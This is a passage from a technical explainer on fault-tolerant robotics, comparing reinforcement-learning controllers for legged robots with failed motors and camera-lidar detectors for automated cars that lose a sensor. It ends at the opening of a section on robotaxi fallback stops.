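Four-legged robots typically have twelve motors, three in each leg. One motor swings the leg sideways at the hip, one swings it forwards and backwards, and one bends the knee. When a motor loses power, its joint swings freely and the leg can fold under the robot's weight. A jammed gear locks the joint instead, so the leg is stiff but can still carry weight.

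Two groups at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa published contrasting designs. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller for Kyon, a 68 kg robot, that learned its own way of walking with each fault. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) gave the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot, four controllers and a network that diagnoses the fault and selects one. The Go2 design is active fault-tolerant control, while Kyon's is closer to passive.

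### Information that exists only in the simulator

Both groups trained their robots in simulation by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries out movements, and a formula called the reward scores them, for instance by how closely the robot follows a commanded speed and how little energy it uses. One neural network, the actor, turns sensor readings into movements. A second, the critic, estimates how much reward the robot will receive from its current situation onward. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat movements that turn out better than this estimate.

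Only the actor runs on the real robot, so the critic can use facts that no sensor on the robot measures, such as which motor the simulator has just disabled. Roboticists call this privileged information.

*Saving the Limping* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of teacher-student training for faults. It trained a Unitree A1 robot to walk with a locked joint. A teacher network received the number of the locked joint, along with other privileged information, and condensed these inputs into eight numbers. A student network learned to reproduce those numbers from the last 50 sensor readings. With this controller, the real robot kept walking for the full 20 seconds in all the reported tests. With a controller trained without faults, it lasted about one second when the researchers locked a knee through the software.

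### Kyon: one controller for every fault

Kyon's actor receives the angles of the joints, the tilt and turning rate of the body, the positions of the feet, the commanded velocity and its own previous output. It receives the current readings and the previous two sets, taken 50 times a second. It also receives a map of the ground height around each foot. The critic receives 61 further numbers from the simulator, including the speed of each joint, the torque of each motor and which feet are touching the ground. Twelve of the 61 form a mask, with a 1 for each healthy joint and a 0 for each faulty one.

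Both networks compress their input into a list of 32 numbers, called a latent representation. The critic's list, r, depends on the privileged information, while the actor's list, r̂, depends only on its recent readings. Training minimises

L = L_π + λ₁L_V + λ₂L_ε + λ₃ · E[(r̂ − r)²]

The first three terms come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. L_π makes movements more likely if they earned more reward than the critic predicted, L_V penalises errors in the critic's estimates, and L_ε keeps the actor's movements varied. Gravina and colleagues added the fourth term, which trains the actor to bring its 32 numbers closer to the critic's. Since the critic's numbers can depend on which joints are dead, the actor may have to infer something about the fault from its own movements to match them.

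To simulate a fault, the program reduces the torque of one motor. Normally, the torque is

τ = K_p(q_ref − q) − K_d·q̇

where q_ref is the joint angle that the actor requests, q is the actual angle, q̇ is the joint's speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed settings. For a faulty joint, the program multiplies τ by a number k between 0 and 1. Suppose a joint is at rest, 0.1 radians short of its target. With K_p at 300, a healthy motor applies 30 newton-metres. A motor with k = 0.25 applies 7.5, and a dead motor applies nothing.

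In each 20-second training run, a random joint fails at a random moment and stays faulty until the end. Faults start at k = 0.25 because complete power loss severely disrupts walking. Whenever the robot follows its commands well enough with a faulty joint, k for that joint falls by 0.0125 in the next run. A joint therefore needs at least 20 successful runs before its motor fails completely.

The actor also controls how quickly the robot steps. Besides the joint angles, it outputs a number a that sets the step frequency:

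ν = 1.25 + 1.25·a

Here ν is in cycles per second, so an output of 0.4 raises the frequency from 1.25 to 1.75. The frequency determines when each foot should be on the ground, and the reward favours keeping to this schedule. Gravina and colleagues argue that small robots can often recover with a series of quick steps, but that a heavy robot has too much inertia and too little spare torque to do this, so it has to time its steps well instead.

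The researchers did not prescribe what Kyon should do with a faulty leg. Only two of the ten reward terms change when there is a fault. The term for keeping to the timetable excludes faulty legs, and the term for standing in a set posture applies only when every joint is healthy.

### How Kyon walks with a dead motor

In the main test, 1,024 simulated robots each lost a random motor after five seconds and had to keep going for another 20 seconds. Gravina and colleagues compared the full method with three variants: one without the added loss term, one without past readings, and one whose actor received the privileged information directly. The full method came closest to the performance of the variant with privileged information. Knee motor failures were generally the hardest to handle.

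When a knee motor failed, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, but when a hip motor failed, it could still use that leg's other joints for balance. In a second simulator, the controller also handled stairs of a shape it had not trained on and ramps of up to 13 degrees.

To test whether the adjustable step frequency helped, the researchers trained a version without it and disabled the front left knee in tests of both. Both versions changed to a three-legged gait, but the one without the adjustable frequency made irregular, unnecessary foot contacts and moved more jerkily. The full version stepped faster when standing on one leg and more slowly when standing on two.

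The evidence from the real robot is much more limited. Kyon had no camera system to produce the ground map, so the researchers set the map to zero and tested on flat ground. The paper shows the robot continuing to walk after its rear left knee lost power, but gives no success rate.

Gravina and colleagues also varied the number of readings that the actor receives. Going from one reading to two, only 20 milliseconds apart, brought the largest improvement, and going to three, five or seven added little. A single reading shows the gap between the requested and the actual angle of a joint, but every moving joint has such a gap. A second reading may help because it shows whether the gap is closing, which it may not be if the motor is dead.

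Some or all of the improvement could instead come from estimating speeds rather than detecting faults. The speeds of the joints and feet can also be worked out from two readings, and they are among the critic's privileged numbers too. The researchers measured how closely the actor's 32 numbers agreed with the critic's, but not whether the dead motor can be identified from the actor's numbers. A small classifier trained to identify the fault from those numbers could test this. Without such a test, it is unclear whether Kyon recognises a dead motor or has only learned a way of walking that tolerates one.

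### The Go2: four listed conditions

Turrisi and colleagues define four conditions: no failure, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A fault-detection network receives a short history of the robot's movements and outputs a probability for each condition. During training, the simulator supplies the correct condition. The system then activates the matching "expert", a small network trained only on that condition. With one expert the robot trots, with two others it walks on three legs, and with the fourth it often has to drag its body along the ground with its front legs.

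All four experts share an encoder that condenses the sensor readings. Only one expert runs at a time, so more can be added without slowing down the robot's computer. A separate network estimates the robot's speed, because the usual methods rely on assumptions about ground contact that fail when the body is dragging.

The list omits the right legs because the robot is symmetrical, and a failed right leg should need the mirror image of the gait for the matching left leg. If engineers add these mirror images, the list covers six of the eleven conditions in which no more than two legs have failed. It leaves out the loss of both front legs, both legs on one side, or two diagonally opposite legs.

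The list is also coarse, because a leg counts as failed if any of its three joints has a fault. The same expert has to handle a leg with one dead motor and a leg with three. Kyon's controller has no category for failed legs and can still use a leg with a dead hip motor.

*Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (Hou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides faults by kind. On SOLO8, a robot with only eight joints, a fault discriminator chooses between controllers for healthy, locked and powerless joints. The controllers developed distinct gaits. The robot steps normally when healthy, sways as it walks with a locked leg, and hops on three legs when one loses power.

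### What each mode may give up

The four experts need different rewards as well as different training faults. A healthy robot should keep its body off the ground, but a robot without hind legs may be unable to move unless it drags its body. If the usual penalty for touching the ground still applied, training would discourage one of the few ways in which this robot can get about. Turrisi and colleagues therefore switch parts of the reward on and off according to the number of failed legs:

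| What the reward favours | No failed leg | One failed leg | Two failed hind legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed and turning rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the body from leaning sideways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the body level from front to back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holding the body at a set height | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping the body off the ground | Yes | Yes | No |
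| Keeping the centre of mass above the healthy feet | No | Yes | No |
| Holding the front hips at a set height | No | No | Yes |
| Saving effort and moving smoothly | All joints | Working joints | Working joints |

"Level" here means parallel to the terrain. Of the 21 reward terms, 15 depend on which legs or joints have failed, compared with two of ten for Kyon. The engineers used these conditions to set what the robot may sacrifice in each mode, and training then produced a gait within those limits.

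This still does not fully define a degraded mode. A reward for staying level encourages the robot to do so but does not prevent it from tipping over. The reward also does not specify where a mode is suitable. In the test on the real robot, the researchers had the Go2 drag itself only over flat ground, but no rule in the system restricts dragging to such ground.

The reward for following the commanded speed is also the same for a damaged robot as for a healthy one. It is exp(−e²/0.05), where e is the error in metres per second, so a robot moving 0.3 metres per second too slowly gets 17 per cent of the full reward. A designer who wanted the degraded robot to slow down would have to limit the speed commands it receives.

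The robot enters and leaves a mode when the fault-detection network's output changes. During the hardware test, the researchers switched off both hind legs, switched them on again and later switched off the left hind leg alone. The paper has no separate exit conditions like the delivery robot's, so an intermittent fault could make the Go2 change gait repeatedly. Hou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by letting simulated faults disappear during training, so that their controller was trained to return to a normal gait.

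### Four experts against a single policy

Turrisi and colleagues compared their system of experts with a single policy trained by PPO, using 8,192 simulated robots. Both earned about the same reward when all legs were healthy. The experts did better with one failed leg, and their advantage was greatest when both hind legs had failed. This fits the idea that one network has difficulty learning movements as different as trotting and dragging.

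The experts also needed less computing power. With three layers of 32 neurons each, they did about as well as the single policy with three layers of 128. This makes the design attractive for planetary rovers and other robots with small computers.

Hou and colleagues found a larger difference on SOLO8. Their single policy, trained on healthy, locked and powerless legs together, learned almost nothing about coping with power loss. It also fell more often than a normal policy when the robot was healthy.

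Specialisation increases the amount of simulation needed for training, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues ran more than 16,000 simulated robots in parallel, or roughly 4,096 per condition. At that rate, training an expert for every pair of failed motors would require 66 × 4,096, or about 270,000 robots. The researchers expect that a longer list of faults would need more simulation or more sharing between experts.

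Their comparison measures reward but not how often the robots fell or how far they got, which an operator would want to know. An operator would also want to know how accurate the fault detectors are, but neither Turrisi and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report this.

The second omission matters a lot for a robot that acts on every diagnosis. Hou and colleagues' discriminator runs 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 18 errors an hour. Some would last only a fiftieth of a second and do little harm. But if a detector briefly reported two failed hind legs while a healthy robot was trotting down a rocky slope, the wrong expert could cause a fall. Readers cannot tell how close the robot came to this from the rewards that Turrisi and colleagues report.

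### Estimating the health of each joint

A controller can use a diagnosis without a list of modes. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) trained a network called HealthNet to estimate how much control remains over each joint, from 0 for none to 1 for a healthy joint. HealthNet uses the current reading and the last ten pairs of readings and commands. A single policy receives the estimates as additional input, so it can rely less on a weak joint while still using it.

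In training, the program draws a health value h for each joint and multiplies the policy's command for that joint by h. HealthNet learns by minimising the average squared difference between its estimates and the true values.

Their experiments separate the benefit of training with faults from the benefit of recognising them. The table shows the average reward of simulated robots with one to eight degraded joints:

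| Controller | Go2, flat ground | Go2, rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| Trained with faults, no health estimate | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Trained with faults and a health estimate | 36.1 | 27.9 |

On both kinds of ground, exposure to faults accounted for only about a quarter of the total improvement, and the rest came with the health estimate. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the separate estimates with a single number for the health of the whole robot. The policy then reached 82 per cent of its full performance, compared with 75 per cent without any estimate. Knowing the location of the fault therefore seems to be more useful than knowing its overall severity.

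The simulated fault differs from Kyon's, however. The Go2 policy commands a change from each joint's default angle. A health value of 0 cancels this change, but the motor still works and pushes the joint back to its default angle. A "disabled" joint is therefore stiff, more like a locked joint than one without power. A policy trained on stiff legs might put weight on a leg that would fold if its motor really lost power.

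In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a Go2 robot and trained an estimator to output a fault probability for each of the twelve leg joints. For the first 3,000 rounds of training, the policy received the true faults, because the untrained estimator's outputs would have been random guesses. In one simulated sequence with a new fault every second, the estimator settled on the correct joint within about 0.05 seconds.

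To pick up an object ahead and to its right, the robot normally leans that way. If the right front leg is weak, leaning puts more weight on the leg least able to support it. A second module therefore uses the estimated fault to adjust the lean before the legs carry it out. In one test with a weakened front left knee, the module reduced that leg's share of the weight from 30 to 20 per cent while the arm still reached its target.

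In simulations where six representative joints lost all power one at a time, 81 per cent of the robots stayed upright. Without the fault estimate, the policy that controls the legs kept only 53 per cent upright, even though it had also trained with faults. The fallback is a more cautious posture, which can reduce the robot's reach. The module learned how much to lean from the rewards for staying upright and reaching the target, and Zhong and colleagues did not specify a separate posture for each fault.

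### New severities and new combinations

In the published tests, neither Kyon nor the Go2 with four experts faced a fault of any severity that it had not seen in training. Kyon trained on power loss in all twelve joints and was tested with the same faults, though on new stairs and ramps. Turrisi and colleagues tested the Go2 only in the four conditions on their list.

The designs would probably go wrong in different ways. If both front legs failed, the Go2 system would still have to activate one of its four experts. It might activate the one for a failed left front leg, which relies on the right front leg, which has also failed. Engineers could add a rule that makes the robot lie down when no condition has a high probability, but this would not help if the network gave a high probability to the wrong condition.

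Kyon's controller doesn't have to classify a fault. If a motor had 60 per cent of its torque left, the controller's internal representation might fall somewhere between those for a healthy motor and a very weak one, and the robot's gait might too. This interpolation is plausible but untested, and there is less reason to expect it to work when two motors are dead at once. Kyon's controller also sends no fault report to an operator. The Go2's detector produces a diagnosis that could be shown on a screen, but the diagnosis would be wrong for a fault not on its list.

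*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of performance on fault combinations not seen in training. The team weakened two motors at a time on a simulated Unitree Go1. They trained on 44 of the 66 possible pairs of its 12 motors and kept the other 22 for testing. In 30 per cent of the training runs both motors were healthy, in 50 per cent each had between 5 and 20 per cent of its torque, and in 20 per cent both were dead.

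None of their controllers has a fault detector. The one they propose processes the readings of each joint separately and then exchanges information between neighbouring joints, within each leg and around the ring of four hips. They compared it with a plain network of similar size:

| | Plain network | Network structured like the body |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed upright with unseen pairs, after training with faults | 88% | 94% |
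| Stayed upright with the same pairs, after training without faults | 69% | 60% |

Training with faults therefore helped a great deal, even though the test pairs were new. The structured network did better than the plain one only after this training; without it, the plain network survived more often.

The test also included new severities, such as motors with 2.5, 25 or 50 per cent of their torque, and new mixtures, such as one dead motor and one weak one. Only 26 of the 81 combinations of severities in the test had appeared in training. You and colleagues averaged over all 81, so they give no separate figure for new severities. Training already included dead motors, the worst possible case, so every new severity fell between two that the robots had experienced.

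When You and colleagues ran the fault-trained networks on healthy robots, none of the robots fell, but they followed the commanded speed much less closely than with networks trained without faults. The typical error was about six times as large for the plain network and about four times as large for the structured one. A robot could avoid this by using a controller trained only for normal walking until a fault detector found a problem, provided the detector rarely raised false alarms.

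There is little evidence from real robots on combinations of faults not seen in training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained their A1 robot with only one locked joint at a time, then locked several at once. They reported that it could still move forward safely, but gave no figures. Zhong and colleagues' system does not yet handle several faults at once.

### New kinds of fault

Zhong and colleagues did test a new kind of fault on real hardware. Their policy had trained only on weakened and dead motors, and they then locked a joint. The robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on tables 50, 75 and 90 cm high, with 20 attempts per height. Added up over the three heights, the results were:

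| Fault | Stayed upright | Placed the object |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened motor | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Dead motor | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked joint (not in training) | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

The policy coped with the new fault, though less well than with the familiar ones. At the highest table, where the robot has to tilt steeply upwards, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 attempts with a locked joint and placed the object in 9. Zhong and colleagues attribute the missed placements to the posture module, which limited the tilt to keep the robot from falling.

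A locked joint is a fairly mild test of how the system handles a new kind of fault. Like a dead motor, the joint doesn't follow commands, so an estimator trained on weak motors has a good chance of detecting it. The trials counted falls and placements, so it is unclear whether the estimator identified the locked joint or the robot stayed upright without a correct diagnosis.

The most varied examples come from *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI. The researchers trained one policy on a huge variety of randomly generated robots, with two legs or four and with or without wheels. The idea is that a robot with a damaged leg is another unfamiliar body for the policy to control. When the researchers locked a knee, which training had not included, the robot switched to walking on its other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it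 began to step.

LocoFormer uses a much longer history than Kyon, up to about 18 seconds in one configuration. It can retain information across a fall and do better at the next attempt, but a robot on a staircase may not get another chance. Kyon needs only two or three readings, perhaps because it always has the same body and a short list of possible faults, whereas a policy that could be controlling almost any body has more to infer. LocoFormer's damage examples are the company's own demonstrations, with no failure rates, and its policy does not report what it has detected.

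None of these studies tested a joint that responds late, a motor that cuts in and out, or a fault in the sensors that measure the joint angles. Zhang and colleagues leave delays, changing faults and combined sensor and motor faults to future work. A faulty angle sensor could be especially misleading, because all these controllers depend on its readings. If the sensor froze, its readings would look like those from a locked joint, even though the leg was moving normally. A detector trained only on motor faults could then mistake this for a broken motor and change the gait of a robot whose legs all worked.

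## Driving perception that loses a camera or a laser scanner

Automated cars usually carry several kinds of sensor, so when one fails, another may still cover the same stretch of road. Cameras record colour and texture, which help to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but distance cannot be measured directly from a single image. A lidar, or laser scanner, sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to each point that reflects them. The positions of these points are accurate, but few of the points fall on small or distant objects.

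A detector combines camera and laser scanner (lidar) data to find cars, pedestrians and other objects and place a three-dimensional box around each one. Researchers often test detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more objects of the ten classes and falls when it makes false detections. A detection counts only if it lies within a set distance of the real object, and mAP averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

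### How a detector combines images and lidar points

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, introduced a detector called CMT, which later work often uses for comparison. One network turns the images into a list of feature vectors, X_C, each describing a patch of an image. Another turns the lidar points into a list X_L, each describing a patch of ground seen from above. CMT then uses a fixed set of object queries, Q. A query is a list of numbers that starts from a point in the space around the car and can end up describing one object there. A decoder, f, lets every query collect information from both lists:

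Z = f(Q, [X_L; X_C])

The square brackets mean CMT joins the two lists end to end. Small networks then turn each updated query in Z into a class and a box.

Yan and colleagues trained CMT on complete input and then removed one kind of sensor. They also trained separate versions that only ever had lidar or only ever had cameras. The table gives the mAP of each:

| Sensors available in the test | Version trained on those sensors only | CMT trained on complete input | CMT trained with sensor dropout |
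|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 69.1 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Lidar only | 62.4 | 48.7 | 61.7 |
| Cameras only | 40.6 | 0.0 | 38.3 |

Without lidar, the network trained on complete input detected nothing, although cameras alone are enough for a score of about 40. According to *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024), CMT cannot extract geometric information from images when the lidar is missing. This is probably because lidar supplies accurate positions during training, so the network can reduce its errors by using images mainly to identify objects and does not have to learn distance from them.

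Some detectors, such as BEVFusion, convert the camera features to the same overhead grid as the lidar features and stack the two. If a sensor is missing, zeros have to fill its half of the stack, and the later layers have not been trained on such input.

### Dropping sensors during training

The basic remedy is sensor dropout, which was used for the results in the last column of the table. In some training steps, the program withholds all camera data or all lidar data, and the network still has to find the objects. Yan and colleagues' version recovered nearly all the accuracy of the single-sensor networks.

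The score also rose by 1.2 points when both sensors worked, but Yan and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so the gain may be due to chance. By contrast, fault training had made the healthy Go1 robots less accurate.

The choice of which sensor to drop matters more. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, dropped one kind of sensor in half of the training steps and varied how often each was the one to go:

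| Sensor dropped in those steps | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lidar | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| Each equally often | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| Always cameras | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

A network trained to cope only with missing cameras was almost useless without lidar, which suggests that training for one fault may give little protection against others. The uneven schedules also reduced accuracy with both sensors working, by 1 and 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues did not train a version without dropout, so their results do not show the total loss of accuracy from dropout.

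Dropout makes some fusion designs more robust than others. With the same equal dropout schedule, UniBEV scored 35.0 on cameras alone and BEVFusion scored 22.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to UniBEV's better match between camera and lidar features on the overhead grid. Averaging the available features, instead of stacking them with zeros in place of the missing ones, raised UniBEV's camera-only score only slightly, from 34.4 to 35.1.

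### MoME: a decoder for each object

A network trained with dropout still sends every query through the same decoder, where data from a damaged sensor can spoil data from a healthy one. MoME, the detector in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), has three decoders. One reads only lidar features, one reads only camera features and one reads both. A router picks a decoder for each query, whereas the Go2 robot picks one gait expert for its whole body.

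Suppose a fault narrows the lidar's view to the 120 degrees ahead. One query starts from a point near a van in front of the car, and another from a point near a cyclist behind it. MoME handles them in four steps:

1. It projects each query's point onto the lidar's overhead grid and onto a camera image.
2. It cuts out a window around each projected point. On the lidar grid, the window covers 5 by 5 cells, or about 3 by 3 metres.
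3. The router reads only the features in these windows and outputs three probabilities, one for each decoder. The van's windows contain both kinds of data, so the combined decoder should get the highest probability. The cyclist's lidar window is empty, so the camera decoder should.
4. Each decoder processes the queries that it receives, and MoME merges the results into one list of boxes.

The system takes 274 milliseconds per scene because each query passes through only one decoder. A version that runs all three decoders takes 310 milliseconds, and CMT takes 270.

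Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on complete data for 20 rounds. They then froze them and trained the router for two more rounds, dropping the lidar in a third of cases, the cameras in a third and nothing in the rest. The router's loss was

L = Σᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ)

where pᵢ holds the three probabilities for query i, yᵢ is the label and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right label a low probability. If the program had dropped the lidar, the label for every query was "camera decoder". If it had dropped the cameras, the label was "lidar decoder", and otherwise "combined decoder".

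The router learns to recognise which sensor is missing, and the engineers decided in advance what to do about it. The labels do not depend on which decoder would have produced the best box. No label covers the loss of both sensors, so the router would have to choose a decoder even if none had usable data.

### Accuracy with lost and damaged sensors

The table compares MoME with CMT trained with dropout. The last column shows the percentage of queries that MoME's router sent to the combined, lidar and camera decoders:

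| Condition | CMT | MoME | Combined / lidar / camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 70.3 | 71.2 | 94 / 0 / 6 |
| All cameras lost | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Lidar lost | 38.3 | 42.5 | 8 / 0 / 92 |
| Lidar view narrowed to 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 | 38 / 0 / 62 |
| 4 of 32 lidar beams left | 54.9 | 55.0 | not reported |
| 1 of 32 lidar beams left | 25.9 | 30.5 | not reported |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 65.0 | 65.6 | 81 / 15 / 4 |
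| Fog | 66.3 | 67.9 | 99 / 0 / 1 |
| Snow | 62.6 | 63.5 | 95 / 0 / 5 |
| Strong sunlight | 63.6 | 65.2 | 94 / 0 / 6 |

MoME's advantage is biggest when the lidar's view is narrowed. With 120 degrees remaining, a third of the full circle, the router sent 38 per cent of the queries to the combined decoder, roughly as expected if the queries were spread evenly around the car. When Park and colleagues narrowed the view to 60 degrees, CMT's score fell to 35.0, lower than its score with no lidar at all, while MoME scored 44.0.

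This result depends on the small windows. A version of the router that could read features from the whole scene scored only 25.7 with the 120-degree view.

Both detectors did badly in the single-beam test. MoME scored 30.5 with one working beam but 42.5 with none, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the lidar. Park and colleagues do not discuss this result. Perhaps the router, which was trained only on full lidar data or none, treats the lidar as present because one beam still leaves enough points near the car.

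### What the router recognises

The only sensor faults in MoME's training were the complete loss of the lidar and the complete loss of all cameras. A narrowed view and missing beams are less severe versions of those faults, and the router handled the narrowed view well. Weather is closer to a new kind of fault because it alters the data as well as removing some of it. In fog, snow and sunlight, the router chose decoders almost exactly as it did in clear conditions, so there is little sign that it recognised a fault. MoME still scored slightly better than CMT in these conditions.

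Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, reran MoME with a wider range of faults, including lidar crosstalk, in which one lidar picks up another's pulses and records false points. They used the second of five severity levels. Their results allow a comparison between damaged data and no data from the same sensor:

| Fault | mAP with the damaged sensor | mAP with that sensor removed |
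|---|---|---|
| Lidar crosstalk | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Impulse noise in the camera images | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Gaussian noise in the camera images | 62.1 | 63.2 |

In all three cases, MoME would have done better without the faulty sensor, but the router did not exclude it effectively. The router had learned to react to missing points, whereas crosstalk adds false ones. The drop under crosstalk is surprisingly large, since three other fusion detectors have published crosstalk scores between 67 and 69, averaged over all five severities. Thai and colleagues do not explain the drop, and the way they generated the false points may have contributed to it, so the result needs an independent check.

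The router therefore seems to detect missing data better than wrong data. It also doesn't identify the cause. Even with healthy sensors, it sends 6 per cent of queries to the camera decoder, which Park and colleagues attribute to small or distant objects that reflect few laser pulses. The router can thus treat a distant pedestrian the same way as a blind patch in the lidar.

Engineers could build a fault alarm from the routing. If the share of queries going to the camera decoder jumps from 6 to 92 per cent, the lidar has very probably failed. Mud on the lenses raised the lidar decoder's share from 0 to 15 per cent, which might also be detectable. Fog would not trigger the alarm. Park and colleagues did not test the router as a fault detector, so its miss and false-alarm rates are unknown.

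*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses the same three decoding routes, but its router also receives a summary of the driving conditions across the whole scene. During training, the network learns to match this summary to a written description of the scene, and afterwards it infers the summary from the sensors alone. SARFusion scored 69.2 in fog and 68.3 in strong sunlight. These scores are not directly comparable with MoME's, because the same model, CMT, scored 61.4 in Zhao and colleagues' fog test and 66.3 in Park and colleagues'. The scene summary raised accuracy in the standard test by only 0.3 points, and Zhao and colleagues do not report its separate effect in bad weather.

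### Newer tests and repairs

Thai and colleagues also tried to repair damaged camera and lidar features before they reached MoME's decoders. They trained small extra networks to do this and left the detector unchanged. The average score over 21 kinds of corruption rose from 62.2 to 63.2, while the score with healthy sensors fell by half a point. The score under crosstalk rose only to 16.3. The repair is a form of masking, and Thai and colleagues caution that its internal signals are not a calibrated measure of sensor health.

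Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar add-on in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*. It works after the features have been combined, suppressing regions affected by a sensor fault. They report gains of 1.2 per cent when cameras drop out and 4.4 per cent in low light.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a detector that compares features from the camera and the laser scanner, treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, and gives unreliable camera features less weight. However, disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. On the related task of labelling every point in a scene, its score fell by 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor.

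Most of these tests damage one sensor at a time. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 camera and lidar corruptions for a map-building task, including a complete camera failure combined with lidar crosstalk. That combination would be hard for MoME because it would leave only the lidar, the sensor that gave it the most trouble. Competitions have partly moved to other subjects. None of the five tracks of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), held in 2025, focused on sensor failure, although the track on driving with language included a score for corrupted input.

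Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) say in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that robust fusion masks a degraded sensor without identifying it. They have released software that can inject 94 faults into camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. The faults come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Every frame has a label with the fault's category, severity and the part affected, so developers could use the recordings to train and test a detector that identifies the fault. They show examples of the damaged data but do not test any detectors on it.

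### From detection range to speed

The planner is the part of an automated car that chooses its path and speed. MoME gives the planner a list of boxes in the same format whether or not the lidar works. If the list contains no pedestrian, it doesn't indicate whether the road is empty or the detector's range has shrunk.

For the planner, the most important number is the distance at which the detector reliably finds an obstacle. Solving the stopping-distance formula for the delivery robot for speed gives

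v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

where d is now the detection range. Take a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A car that detects obstacles at 50 metres can then drive at up to 64 km/h and still stop in time. If a fault halves the range to 25 metres, the limit falls to about 42 km/h.

The reaction time includes the detector's processing time, which matters more at high speed. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), on driverless racing, calculates that at 300 km/h, 200 milliseconds of processing adds about 17 metres to the range a car needs.

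How much a sensor affects a car's safe speed also depends on the situation. *Infrastructure-Assisted Collaborative Perception in Automated Valet Parking* (2024) compared self-parking cars with and without lidar. When a pedestrian crossed in front, the maximum safe speed was 3 metres per second with only a camera and 6 with both a camera and lidar. In a scenario with a turning vehicle, the difference was only 1 metre per second.

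Some planners already adjust speed to what the car can see. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) slows the car as it nears the crest of a hill and its view shrinks, so that it can stop for a vehicle hidden beyond. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) calculates a changing speed limit for a car passing a large parked vehicle. In its example, the car has to start slowing about 20 metres before it reaches the parked vehicle. Such planners could also adjust speed when a broken lidar shortens the car's view, but only if the perception system reports the new range.

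An mAP score cannot show that range. Two damaged detectors could both score 42 even if one finds every pedestrian within 25 metres and none beyond, while the other misses a large share of pedestrians at every distance. A car with the first detector could compensate by driving more slowly, but a car with the second would be unsafe at any normal speed. The score also gives partial credit for boxes up to 4 metres out of place, and an error that large could use up much of a car's braking margin.

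For this reason, accuracy figures do not support some of the safety claims made with them. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained on sensor dropout keeps 85.2 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar, and concludes that this preserves essential safety margins. Neither percentage shows how far away the detector can still find a pedestrian.

A useful report to the planner would give the detection range for each direction and type of object, with its uncertainty. With the lidar view narrowed to the 120 degrees ahead, a car might safely keep its speed on a straight road but have to avoid changing lanes. The router's training labels contain none of the information needed for such a report, so engineers would have to measure detection rates by distance under each fault and decide how many misses are acceptable.

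The report must also reach the planner quickly. If the detection range drops from 50 to 25 metres while the car is travelling at 64 km/h, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about three seconds to slow it to 42 km/h. In that time, the car covers about 47 metres while moving too fast to stop within its detection range. Harder braking shortens this period but increases the risk of a collision from behind. If the remaining range is too short for any useful speed, the car has to pull over or stop.

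## Robotaxis that stop when something goes wrong

When an automated car can no longer drive normally, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". J3016, the engineering society SAE's vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest the car could achieve and J3016 isn't presented as covering safety.

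The fallback is whatever the car does to reach that condition. If somebody is at the wheel, the system can hand over to them. A robotaxi usually has no driver, so its software has to carry out the fallback itself, sometimes with advice from people at a remote centre.

### From normal driving to a stop in the lane

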